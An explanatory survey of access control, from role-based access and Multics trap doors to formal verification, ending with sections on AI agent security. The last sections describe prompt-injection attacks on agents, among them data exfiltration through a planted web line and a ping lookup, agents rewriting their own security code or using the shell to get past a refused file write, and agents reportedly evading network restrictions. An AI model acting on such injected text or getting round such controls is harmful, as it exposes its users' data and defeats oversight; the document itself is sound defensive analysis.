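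Survey respondents reported how long common tasks took with access lists and with roles. Assigning existing permissions to a new user took 12.4 minutes with lists and 6.9 with roles, and removing a departing user's permissions took 7.6 minutes with lists and 4.7 with roles. O'Connor and Loomis valued the time saved at twice the average wage, to cover other employment costs, and applied the results to all large organisations in those industries.

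They estimated that the share of employees with at least some permissions managed through roles rose from about 11 per cent in 2002 to 41 per cent in 2009, and forecast just over 50 per cent by the end of 2010. NIST's website now says that the majority of users in large enterprises "were using RBAC" by then. This is a generous reading of the estimates, which counted anyone with one role in one application.

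For a financial firm with 10,000 employees, the estimated annual savings in 2009 were as follows.

| Source of saving | Amount |
|---|---|
| Administrators' time spent granting and removing permissions | $23,800 |
| Less time lost by staff waiting for access | $298,000 |
| Easier upkeep and review of the access policy | $1,107,400 |
| Total | $1,429,200 |

The shorter task times accounted for under 2 per cent of the benefit. Most of it came from making it easier for managers and auditors to see who could do what. This has mattered more since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required US public companies to report on their internal financial controls. Introducing roles cost an average firm of this size about $2.4 million over 18 months, and the savings would take roughly another 20 months to cover that.

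O'Connor and Loomis estimated that RBAC saved $11 billion nationwide from 1994 to 2009 and cost $5 billion to adopt. They credited NIST with $1.1 billion of the net benefit, mainly because earlier interviews suggested that its work had brought RBAC into use a year sooner.

The totals are rough. The managers estimated their own savings, and the researchers found the managers partly through professional associations and technology blogs, which may have attracted people interested in roles. Finance and information companies made up 43 per cent of the sample. O'Connor and Loomis considered their figures conservative because they left out smaller organisations and several industries. They also put no value on better security, so the study can't show whether roles prevented any fraud or break-ins. Sixteen per cent of respondents who used roles said roles had not made their access policy more efficient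 to maintain.

### Roles in cloud platforms

The main cloud platforms all use roles in 2026, though none follows the standard model exactly. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a person or program takes on a role and receives credentials that expire, often after an hour. Until then, the role's permissions replace the user's own, much like a session with a single active role. But AWS also lets administrators attach permissions directly to users and to some objects, so a list of roles doesn't show every permission.

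Microsoft's Azure adds a scope to each role assignment, so Ann can be a "reader" for a whole department's systems and a "contributor", who can make changes, for one project. The bank can use the same two roles everywhere instead of creating new ones for each project, which reduces role explosion. Google Cloud works similarly. In Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, roles can only add permissions, and an administrator can give one person two conflicting roles.

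Roles also accumulate old permissions. Moolrajani (2023), in *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion*, describes how a user asks for a permission for a one-off task, the administrator adds it to the role, and everyone with that role keeps it. *"Set It and Forget It" Access Control is No Longer Enough*, a post from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, argues that firms need software that shows which permissions people actually have and flags unusual use.

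### The layer that enforces a role

Ferraiolo and Kuhn designed their model mainly for applications rather than general-purpose operating systems, and firms have mostly used it that way. In the 2010 survey, 78 per cent of the organisations with roles used the ones built into their applications. Roles were the main form of access control for 56 per cent of personnel systems but only 22 per cent of network identity services.

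Suppose the bank's payment application stores its records in a database and connects to it through a single account that is allowed to change anything. When Ben approves a payment, the application checks his role and sends the database a command. The database checks only the permissions of the application's account. If a flaw lets Ann insert her own command into a request, the database carries it out and approves payment 731, although she has no role that allows this. The application has become a confused deputy, and the separation of duties fails because it depended entirely on the application to enforce it.

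The bank can move the check into the database. Ann then connects under her own name, and the database applies her role to every command, whichever program sends it. A flaw in the payment application no longer gives her Ben's rights. Someone with root access to the server can still change the database's files directly, because the operating system does not enforce the bank's roles.

An operating system can also enforce roles. SELinux, for example, uses them to limit which types of process a user can start. But the kernel handles a deposit and a correction the same way, as writes to the same file, so it can't enforce the difference between a teller's permissions and a supervisor's. It can ensure that only the database program opens that file, but the database and the payment application must distinguish one transaction from another.

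## How anyone knows that a boundary holds: testing, evaluation and proof

A page table, an access list or a role protects Ben's salary file only if the hardware and software that enforce it work as intended. Ben can't establish this by using the machine, because if Ann tries to open the file and the kernel refuses, he learns only the result of one request made in one way. Security engineers call the evidence that a mechanism enforces its policy "assurance". They get it by attacking the system, examining how its makers designed and built it, or proving mathematical statements about it.

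*The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (Walker, 1980) lists, from the top down, the levels at which errors can enter a system. The policy may not suit the organisation, the specification may not enforce the policy, the program may depart from the specification, the compiler may mistranslate the program, and the hardware may execute instructions incorrectly. Walker, who led the Defense Department's work on computer security, saw the greatest risk in the specification and the program, and very little in the hardware.

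### The 1974 evaluation of Multics

When the Air Force proposed to improve the security of Multics for the Pentagon, Honeywell at first answered that Multics was already secure enough. Karger and Schell attacked the system to show that it wasn't, and published their results in June 1974. They set out to find one security hole in each of the hardware, the software and the operating procedures, using less than half of one person's working time.

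To test the hardware, they wrote a program that once a minute attempted something the processor should refuse or handle safely. Over 1,100 hours it tried more than 3,000 forbidden reads and as many forbidden writes, and no component failed in a way that affected security. But while experimenting with this program, they discovered that the 645 processor did not check access rights on some indirect addresses. Honeywell told them informally that its engineers had introduced the error when they modified MIT's machine, and had then made the same change at every other site.

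The kernel's check on addresses supplied by users also had a flaw. Multics allowed a kind of pointer that moved on to another address each time a program followed it. The kernel followed the pointer once to check the address and again to write. It could therefore approve an address that Ann's program was allowed to use and then write to one that her program wasn't allowed to use.

With holes like these, Karger and Schell could change the kernel's record of who they were. They altered the copy of the user's name that the kernel compared with access lists, but not the copy it printed in messages. They could then open anyone's files while the list of logged-in users showed nothing unusual. They also reset the files' last-modified dates, so the system's logs were no help in detecting them.

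*Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* estimated that the attacks took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. A recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics could have carried them out. The report still rated Multics significantly better than other commercial systems and considered it acceptable, with some additions, for top secret data if every user had at least a secret clearance.

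### A trap door that reached the Pentagon

Karger and Schell also wanted to know whether an attacker could plant a trap door in Multics and have the manufacturer deliver it. They first changed a ring 0 routine so that it looked for a 72-bit password next to one of its arguments. If the password matched, the routine would read or write any word in memory. Otherwise it behaved normally. A tester checking a million passwords a second would need about 150 million years to try them all. Honeywell removed this trap door before it reached other sites.

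Karger and Schell then planted a harmless trapdoor in the version of Multics for the new 6180, on the development machine at MIT. Changing a single instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell distributed it, and Karger and Schell confirmed that it had reached the Air Force's machine in the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, but nobody found it until roughly a year later, when auditors doing an intensive security audit at General Motors noticed an odd error code.

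The Air Force's contract required Honeywell to supply the system's source code, but recompiling the system from that code might not remove every trap door, because the compiler could have one of its own. It could detect when it was compiling the kernel and add a hidden entry point, and detect when it was compiling itself and copy its trap door into the new compiler. Neither trap door would appear in the source code. Ken Thompson later built such a compiler for an early version of Unix and described it in a 1984 lecture. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which was Karger and Schell's report.

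### The classes of the Orange Book

Customers had neither the time nor the skill to study every system like this. In August 1983 a new centre within the NSA published the Orange Book, which set out security classes from D, the lowest, to A1. In 1982 its drafters had named systems they expected to fit each class. Manufacturers submitted their commercial products, and government evaluators decided which class each met.

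| Class | Main additions at this level | Expected example |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | Products nobody had evaluated |
| C1 | Owners can control access to their files | Unix |
| C2 | Logs of users' actions, and no leftover data in new files | IBM mainframes with added security software |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory rules | A modified version of GCOS |
| B2 | A formal policy, and a search for covert channels that use storage | Multics with the Air Force's additions |
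| B3 | A kernel with everything irrelevant to security removed | The planned security-kernel version of Multics |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the specification obeys the policy | SCOMP, a Honeywell minicomputer with a security kernel |

Each higher class combined more protective functions with stronger evidence that they worked, so that a buyer could ask for a class without knowing what went into it. Critics abroad, especially in Britain, objected that the scheme had no class for a simple product with very strong evidence that it worked.

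The final text left out the examples, and the evaluators were not the people who had written it. IBM expected its RACF security software to reach C2, but in 1984 it received C1. Lipner recalls that people at the time blamed its failure to clear old data from new files. Manufacturers and evaluators also argued over which objects needed access controls and whether the logging rules applied to machine-room operators. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries.

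Multics itself had a difficult evaluation, which began in December 1982. Van Vleck describes it in *B2 Security Evaluation*, with help from people who took part. In 1984 the evaluators listed 106 suspected flaws, investigated 84 and confirmed 70. Three-quarters of the confirmed flaws were of no use to an attacker, but five let an attacker take over the whole system. One evaluator, Olin Sibert, had been highly confident that the team would find nothing serious, but he wrote the first successful attack on the evening after their first day of discussion.

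Most of the 70 flaws were simple programming errors, and none was a mistake in the design. Honeywell corrected all but the trivial ones before Multics received its B2 rating in September 1985. By then developers and researchers had been reviewing Multics for well over a decade, and the team still needed one to two person-years to find the five worst flaws. The evaluation clearly improved the system, but it could not show that no other flaws this serious remained.

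### Why few systems reached the higher classes

The drafters expected manufacturers to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the stronger systems that the military wanted. By 1990 Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems that had passed at B2 or above, and the makers of Multics had already cancelled it. Three products had reached B1, and evaluators had completed 12 evaluations at C2. Lipner's figures for 1984 to 1998 show 76 evaluations, including repeat evaluations of new versions, with only 15 at B2 or higher.

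Lipner mainly blames weak demand. As a manager at Digital Equipment, he cancelled the security kernel for its VAX computers in 1990, after a successful field test, because he thought too few customers would buy it. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems. When it considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with a B3 rating. Government buyers often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement.

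MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which slow development and evaluation reduced demand further. Digital conceived its VAX kernel in 1981 but did not begin full field tests until late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer models, the kernel did not support Ethernet networks, and many customers had moved from time-sharing to workstations. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, took five years of evaluation to receive its A1 rating. Export controls blocked foreign sales, and the small market kept prices high.

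The mandatory rules were a third obstacle. They suited few businesses, and the Military Message Experiment had shown how awkward they could be even for officers. Because the Orange Book classes that demanded strong evidence also required these rules, a bank that wanted a thoroughly examined system without military labels had no option above C2. Poor sales of B2 and A1 products are therefore weak evidence of how much customers valued assurance itself. Karger and Schell note that manufacturers said customers wouldn't pay for high assurance, while customers said nobody had offered it in a mainstream product.

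### What the lower classes achieved

The government changed its aim in 1987, when a policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Most large manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated. The yearly number of evaluations had never exceeded six until then, but it reached 17 in 1994.

The strongest argument for the Orange Book is that access controls that owners can set, logs of users' actions and the clearing of reused storage became normal features of commercial systems. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added these features anyway, and thinks the scheme did more harm than good overall.

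A C2 rating was also weak evidence of how secure a system was in daily use. In 1996, Windows NT's rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and with its floppy drives disabled. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, which showed that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book and at first worked in much the same way. In 2014, its American branch concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited itself to testing particular features.

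Whether customers used a protection also depended on how the manufacturer supplied it. Honeywell included the mandatory rules in every copy of Multics. Customers who didn't need them kept all users and data at the lowest level, where the rules had no effect. Karger and Schell argue that this made a great difference, because anyone writing an application for Multics had to make it work with the rules. Other manufacturers sold their secure versions separately, and many application developers didn't know these versions existed, so ordinary programs could fail on them. Android's developers had the same advantage as Multics when they applied SELinux to every phone.

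### Design proof and code proof

From the early 1970s, researchers hoped to replace the contest between testers and programmers with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. Such a proof covers every input rather than only the ones somebody tries, so it covers even a 72-bit password that no tester would guess.

Suppose a kernel's specification allows it to return a file's contents only if the requester is on the access list and has sufficient clearance. A design proof shows that such rules enforce the security policy, and a code proof shows that the program follows them. If a programmer types "or" where the specification has "and", the design proof remains valid, but the kernel gives the file to anyone who meets either condition.

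Even for class A1, the Orange Book required proof only of the design, not of the code. Its drafters had planned a class A2 that required code proof, but they dropped it because the work was so slow. On the Encrypted Packet Interface, an early project, highly trained specialists verified two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, one person would have needed 7 to 20 years to verify SCOMP's kernel of about 10,000 lines. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills. Researchers at the University of California at Los Angeles stopped after verifying 35 to 40 per cent of a small Unix kernel.

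In 1985, Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called reliance on design proof a "travesty of mathematical proof". They objected that one team would write the code while another wrote a specification and proved things about the specification. Peter Neumann of SRI replied that a code proof was worthless if the specification was wrong, and that looking for design flaws brought benefits sooner. He also thought that a manufacturer would release several new versions of a system before anyone finished proving the whole of it.

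Experience supported both sides. On an early project at the System Development Corporation, programmers changed the code without updating the specification, and the mathematicians later derived their formal specification from the finished program. A proof about such a specification can't reveal that the program departed from the original design. On Blacker, the company also made its mathematicians check the design documents and the code, and they found problems early.

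### The seL4 kernel

In 2009 a team in Australia completed a code proof for an entire kernel, seL4. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and the work as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At 250 working days a year, that is fewer than two lines of C per person per day, no faster than in the 1980s. The comparison slightly understates the team's speed, since the 20 person-years included building reusable tools.

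The team proved that for every possible call and input, the C code does only what the specification allows, so the kernel has no buffer overflows and no request can crash it. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the machine and several hundred lines of assembly language were correct. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured system keeps programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. For some processors, the team also proved that the compiled program matches the C code, which removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct.

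Another way to deal with the compiler is to verify it, which Walker considered beyond the state of the art in 1980. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates the first major success, a verified C compiler called CompCert, to 2005.

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware behaves as its manual describes, and they don't cover covert channels that depend on timing, so an attack like Spectre doesn't contradict them. The kernel is small because it leaves file systems, network software and most device drivers to ordinary processes. Linux keeps these in its kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, too many to verify at two lines a day.

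### AI-found flaws and AI-written proofs

AI has made it much easier to find flaws and to write proofs. Models now find many flaws in operating systems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes most software as full of bugs that AI can easily find and exploit. For example, a model helped with Calif's attack on Apple's M5.

AI models that make flaws easier to find weaken existing boundaries without any change to their code. The effort needed to find a kernel's undiscovered flaws gives it some protection. The Multics evaluators, for example, spent one to two person-years finding five. That protection shrinks as models reduce the effort. Manufacturers can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, which helps people whose devices receive updates quickly. Devices that no longer receive updates don't benefit, and each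 published repair shows attackers where to look.

Repairing more flaws also doesn't solve the old problem with "penetrate and patch", which is that nobody knows how many flaws remain. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that developers should use AI to prove flaws absent instead of racing to fix the next one. Galois sells verification work, but the argument doesn't depend on its commercial interest. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that proofs suit language models unusually well because a small program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof. A model can therefore make many mistakes and try again, and nobody has to trust the model.

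In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem presented proofs that Anthropic's model Claude had written about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Such testing can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. At a million inputs a second, trying every four-byte input would take about 72 minutes, but trying every eight-byte input would take more than 500,000 years.

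According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of the project's test programs will finish normally on every input up to 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. While writing the proofs, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, which is 900 times the figure for seL4.

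However, the seL4 proof established much more about each line of code. A library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer. Karger and Schell's first trap door would have passed a test for crashes, because it copied data without crashing anything, but a full code proof would have exposed it. Claude's proofs also apply only to the parts of each library that the test programs use, and to code compiled for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most phones and PCs use Arm or x86 processors, so they run different compiled code.

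Within those limits, the proofs strengthen a boundary in a way that repairs can't. If an image decoder provably has no memory errors, an attacker can't exploit one with a malformed picture to take over the decoder, and the browser's sandbox becomes a second defence instead of the only one. Someone still has to decide what to prove, since a proof checker can't verify that a specification matches what its author meant. The 123 libraries don't include the kernels of Windows, Linux or macOS, so on most computers the boundary between Ann's programs and Ben's still depends on code that people have tested and repaired but not proved.

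## The argument that AI systems are at an earlier stage of the same change

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. Suppose Ben asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. Ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, sends the model Ben's request and a description of each tool it may use. The model outputs text requesting a call to a weather service. The runtime calls the service, adds the forecast to the text, and sends everything back to the model, which then requests the spreadsheet tool. The loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished or the number of steps reaches the runtime's limit.

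Suppose the agent can also read Ben's files and send email, and Ann controls the web page with the forecast. She adds a line telling the agent to email her Ben's salary file. Text that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions when placed in material the agent reads is called prompt injection. If the model follows the instruction, the runtime sends the file, and the kernel allows it because the agent runs with Ben's rights. The model's developer may have trained it to ignore such lines, and Ben may have told it never to send the file. Both precautions are application-level trust, because nothing outside the model stops the email if they fail.

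A number of security researchers argue that agents need the change that operating systems went through. Their argument has four premises:

1. Relying on programs to behave failed once programs could be hostile or attackers could take them over.
2. Enforcing rules outside the program worked better.
3. AI agents today rely largely on the model's own good behaviour.
4. Agents resemble earlier computer systems closely enough for the lesson to carry over.

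The conclusion is that designers should move protection outside the model. Calling agents "an earlier stage" adds a prediction that designers will do so. The recommendation can be right even if the prediction is wrong. For example, an engineer in 1975 could have correctly recommended process isolation for every computer, but IBM's PC went on sale without it in 1981.

### Who makes the argument

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) state the historical premises most directly in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, a report from a workshop on agent security. They compare training a model to be always helpful and harmless with writing software that is always helpful and harmless, and say fifty years of experience have shown that this isn't enough.

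*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) develops the recommendation by treating the model as an untrusted component and putting a reference monitor between the model and everything it can affect, such as files, commands and the network. If the monitor blocks a forbidden action, no security violation has occurred, whether the request came from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims. The design isn't meant to stop models from deceiving people or making things up.

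*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to OpenClaw and similar agents. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant, released in November 2025, that people run on their own computers and connect to their files, messages and online accounts. Jeffrey Snover (2026), a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center, summarized the recommendation as building safe systems instead of waiting for AI itself to be safe.

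In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the related argument in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that safety is not a property of a model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is marketing a product or committing fraud, so they wanted defences where more of the context is visible, such as in email services. Their argument mainly concerns people who misuse a model, rather than attackers who turn someone else's agent against its owner, and it doesn't depend on the history of operating systems.

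### Checking the history

The first premise holds for systems that people were attacking. By 1972, every known tiger team had succeeded in breaking into its target system. But home users of personal computers relied on programs to behave well for twenty years while the industry grew enormously, so this kind of trust was commercially viable even though it didn't protect against attackers.

Evidence for the second premise is good but mostly indirect, because researchers have rarely compared two systems that differ only in where they enforce the rules. Jain and colleagues came close to such a comparison when they moved the rules of Linux's setuid programs into the kernel, which would have kept past attacks from gaining extra rights. Enforcement outside the program has also failed often, as the Multics evaluation and Spectre showed.

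Some of the largest recent gains, such as the fall in Android's memory errors, came mainly from improving the programs themselves. The history therefore supports both improving programs and adding outside enforcement.

Most of the main protection mechanisms existed by 1975, and later ones such as roles and type enforcement were available long before anyone built a language-model agent. If agents are at an earlier stage, it can only be an earlier stage of adopting these mechanisms.

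Even adoption didn't proceed in steady stages. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) sort the agent software of 2022 to 2025 into five generations and match them with operating systems, from the batch systems of the 1950s to "trustworthy" ones such as seL4. To make the last step fit, they describe Unix V6, from 1975, as letting any process read or write any memory address, and present Multics's rings as one of the responses to such weaknesses.

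Multics had protection rings before Unix V6 appeared in 1975, and it had hardware support for them by 1973. Lin and colleagues correctly date the rings to the 1960s in another passage. V6 ran on PDP-11 computers with memory-management hardware, which prevented each process from accessing the memory of other processes or the kernel. The description of V6 by Lin and colleagues better fits the first PDP-11 version of Unix, from 1971, which ran on a machine without that hardware. They are right that root had unrestricted power, but Unix had file permissions for ordinary users well before 1975.

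Protection in computer systems historically went backwards at times, weakening from Multics to Unix and again from Unix to MS-DOS as computing moved to cheaper machines. Designers later had to restore the lost protection on those machines.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents gained new functions faster than protections because their developers treated the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating system developers added each protection against a specific threat, under pressure from attackers. The explanation is convincing for agents but too simple for operating systems, since paging began as a convenience and MIT's early memory boundaries mainly guarded against accidents.

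### Testing the comparison with an operating system

Pirch and colleagues match eight parts of an agent with parts of an operating system. The pairs don't all fit equally well.

| Agent | Operating system | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | User | An attacker can deceive either | The model has no rights of its own and borrows a person's |
| Runtime | Kernel | Each carries out requests and can refuse them | The runtime is often an ordinary program that the agent's tools can alter |
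| Tools | System calls | The model or program acts through them | One tool may accept any command, and new tools can appear at any time |
| Skills | Programs | People install them to add functions | A skill is mostly written advice, so the same skill can lead to different actions |
| Context (the text the model is working from) | Memory | Both hold temporary data | Any part of the context can affect any output |
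| Files | Storage | Both keep data between sessions | Some files contain instructions that steer the model later |
| Gateway | Network | Messages arrive through it | Tools can often make connections without it |
| Timed tasks | Scheduler | Both start work automatically | An operating system's scheduler also takes the processor back from a running program |

It makes sense to treat the model as a user when deciding how far to trust it. An operating system should protect Ben's files even if someone tricks Ann into running a malicious program, and a runtime should do the same if someone tricks the model. But Ann has her own account, so the kernel can distinguish her rights from Ben's. An agent that reads Ann's web page for Ben makes every request in Ben's name. In this respect, the agent is more like Tymshare's compiler, the original confused deputy, than like a separate user.

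The runtime does the same job as a kernel but often lacks a kernel's protection. In many agents of this type, the software that checks file access runs with the same privileges as the software that handles the model's output. Pirch and colleagues got the OpenClaw agent to replace parts of its own program, including security measures. MS-DOS was similarly unprotected, since any program could overwrite it.

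Tools resemble system calls only if they are narrow. Linux has several hundred calls, each with a defined effect, but an agent's shell tool accepts any command line, so the agent may be able to use it to get around a rule on another tool. Li and colleagues found this problem in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the shell.

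Other researchers assign the parts differently. Li and colleagues treat the whole agent as the operating system and the model as its processor, while earlier writers described the model as the kernel. This disagreement shows how loose the comparison is, but the recommendation depends on only two similarities. An attacker must be able to influence whatever chooses the actions, and something the attacker can't influence must be able to refuse those actions. Agents clearly meet the first condition, but whether they can meet the second depends on their design.

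### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested how much today's agents enforce outside the model. They divided OpenClaw-style agents into four groups and chose the one with the most stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, from each:

- OpenClaw itself offers many functions and has no sandbox by default.
- IronClaw puts security first. It runs many of its tools in a sandbox, limits the web addresses they can reach, and has four broad permissions.
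- Nanobot keeps its core under 6,000 lines of code. Its sandbox is off by default, but the researchers turned it on, as its documentation recommends.
- NemoClaw, from the chip maker Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container, filters its network connections and keeps credentials out of its direct reach.

All four put the data from every tool into one shared context, with no separation between tools.

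The researchers ran each agent in its own virtual machine and restored the machine to the same starting state before each attack. Some attacks came from a person allowed to message the agent, and others from a malicious skill. A monitor in the Linux kernel recorded the agent's actions, so the results didn't depend on the agent's own reports. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All four agents used the same model, Qwen3.5-122B.

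The table shows successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox around the computer's files and settings | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
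| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

On every agent, one user could obtain a secret that another user had given it, and an attacker could make it message a stranger.

The sandbox results also support the second premise. Only 2 of 15 sandbox attacks succeeded against the three agents that had a sandbox, compared with all five against OpenClaw. NemoClaw is the most useful comparison with OpenClaw because it runs the same software inside a container. Its container and network filter stopped five attacks, four of them in the sandbox group, but left the separation between users and skills as weak as before.

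The totals are a weaker guide to how dangerous each agent is. Replacing the agent's own code and fetching any web page a user asks for both count as successful attacks, though many people want an agent that can fetch pages for them. IronClaw also scored well partly because it lacked features that four of the attacks needed.

The study excluded coding agents such as Claude Code, whose makers control the environment more tightly. Li and colleagues, who did examine those agents, listed 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks and judged that 11 had a full counterpart in an agent, while 65 had none. Minor and vital mechanisms count equally in this tally, and an agent may not need some of them. All three coding agents they tested can run inside a sandbox, but the sandbox surrounds the whole agent, so a stranger's web page and the user's request still reach the same model inside it. The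 agent acts on either with the same rights.

The third premise is therefore accurate for OpenClaw's default settings but too strong for many other agents, which already have some outer protection and rely on the model to separate the people and sources it deals with.

### Eleven real attacks

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu and colleagues collected eleven attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial or experimental AI products and matched each one to the security principles it violated. The principles were least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance (attackers can't alter the trusted parts), secure information flow, and allowing for human error, which the paper calls the "human weak link". The paper marked secure information flow as violated in every attack, so the table lists only the other principles.

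| Product or attack | What the attacker achieved | Other principles marked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link that sent it out when clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | Made the agent publish its whole file system online | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Made the agent send stored secrets to an outside server | Least privilege |
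| ChatGPT's memory | Planted lasting instructions that sent out later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Made the agent change its own settings to allow the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Ran a script in the user's browser and took over the account | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Made command-line tools print codes that controlled the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
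| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Cursor | Stole passwords and keys through a malicious support ticket | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Sent out secret keys through the "ping" command | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | Got an agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal and run it | Least privilege, human weak link |

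Claude Code already had a check outside the model. It required the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its designers had overlooked one channel. They let ping, which tests whether another computer responds, run without approval. Ping finds the other computer by looking up its name. A malicious instruction in a code file led the agent to put a secret key into that name, so the lookup delivered the key to the attacker's server.

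The eleven cases show that the old principles can describe attacks on agents, but not how many attacks the principles cover. The researchers don't say how they chose the cases. Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the 2025 report, discovered or published ten of them, and he specialises in making AI products leak data through prompt injection. Such an attack violates secure information flow almost by definition. Matching cases to principles also involves judgement, and the paper's table and written descriptions differ on three of the eleven. A better test would draw cases at random from all reported flaws in agents, have several people classify them separately, and count how many fit no principle.

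Naming the violated principle also doesn't mean that anyone knows how to enforce it. For most of the eleven, the proposed defence comes with a warning that it is incomplete, would restrict the agent too much, or depends on unsolved research.

### Knowing what to forbid

Most of those warnings concern policy rather than mechanism. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's purpose changes with each request, and somebody or something has to work out the permissions from a sentence of ordinary English. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 7745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose the right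 to comment. If the issue refers to a second one, the agent may need to read that too to write a good summary.

The point where a system can enforce a rule may provide too little information about what the agent is doing. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a click at a given position on the screen might post a comment or delete a project. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) makes the same point about kernels. Linux has no record that a process exists to answer a customer's question, or of who authorized it to open a network connection. Operating systems have always had this problem. For example, a bank teller's deposit and a supervisor's correction can both be writes to the same file. Agents make the problem worse because no programmer has defined their transactions in advance.

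The similarity is therefore close for mechanisms but weak for policies. Existing operating systems can stop an agent from reaching the salary file, but they can't enforce a rule that the agent may share salaries only when Ben would want it to.

### Could better-trained models carry the load?

The opposing view is that developers should concentrate on training models to recognise and refuse harmful requests. A trained model can judge a request by its meaning, which a kernel has no access to, and it can still do useful work that nobody thought to permit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences in the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it take effort and reduce speed and usefulness.

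Some of the best evidence for this view comes from tests by Pirch and colleagues. Replacing Qwen with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw reduced the number of successful attacks from 16 to 5, while NemoClaw's container reduced it only to 11. GPT-5.5 also stopped all five attacks that the container had blocked. They conclude that the choice of model had a "negligible impact" on a substantial part of the attacks. That is fair for IronClaw, where GPT-5.5 reduced the number of successful attacks only from 7 to 6, but it understates the effect in OpenClaw.

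However, to save money, the researchers didn't rewrite the failed OpenClaw attacks to suit the new model, whereas a real attacker would. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at first refused to reveal another user's secret in IronClaw, but revealed it after a simple prompt injection. Five attacks that failed against GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw succeeded against the same model in IronClaw, so its refusals depended partly on the surrounding software or the wording of the request. Attackers who adapt their methods have repeatedly beaten defences trained into models.

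A low failure rate offers less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model that correctly denies forbidden access 99 per cent of the time. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A correct reference monitor applies the same rule to every attempt, so repeating a forbidden request does not help. Removing an action from the monitor's permitted list also leaves everything already forbidden still forbidden, whereas retraining a model to refuse one more action does not guarantee that it will still refuse the others.

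This advantage depends on the monitor being correct and covering every route, as the ping attack showed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around their network restrictions through a shared software service, so some people doubt that outside controls can contain very capable models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the service violated complete mediation and that designers should close such routes, though it concedes that this is difficult in large systems.

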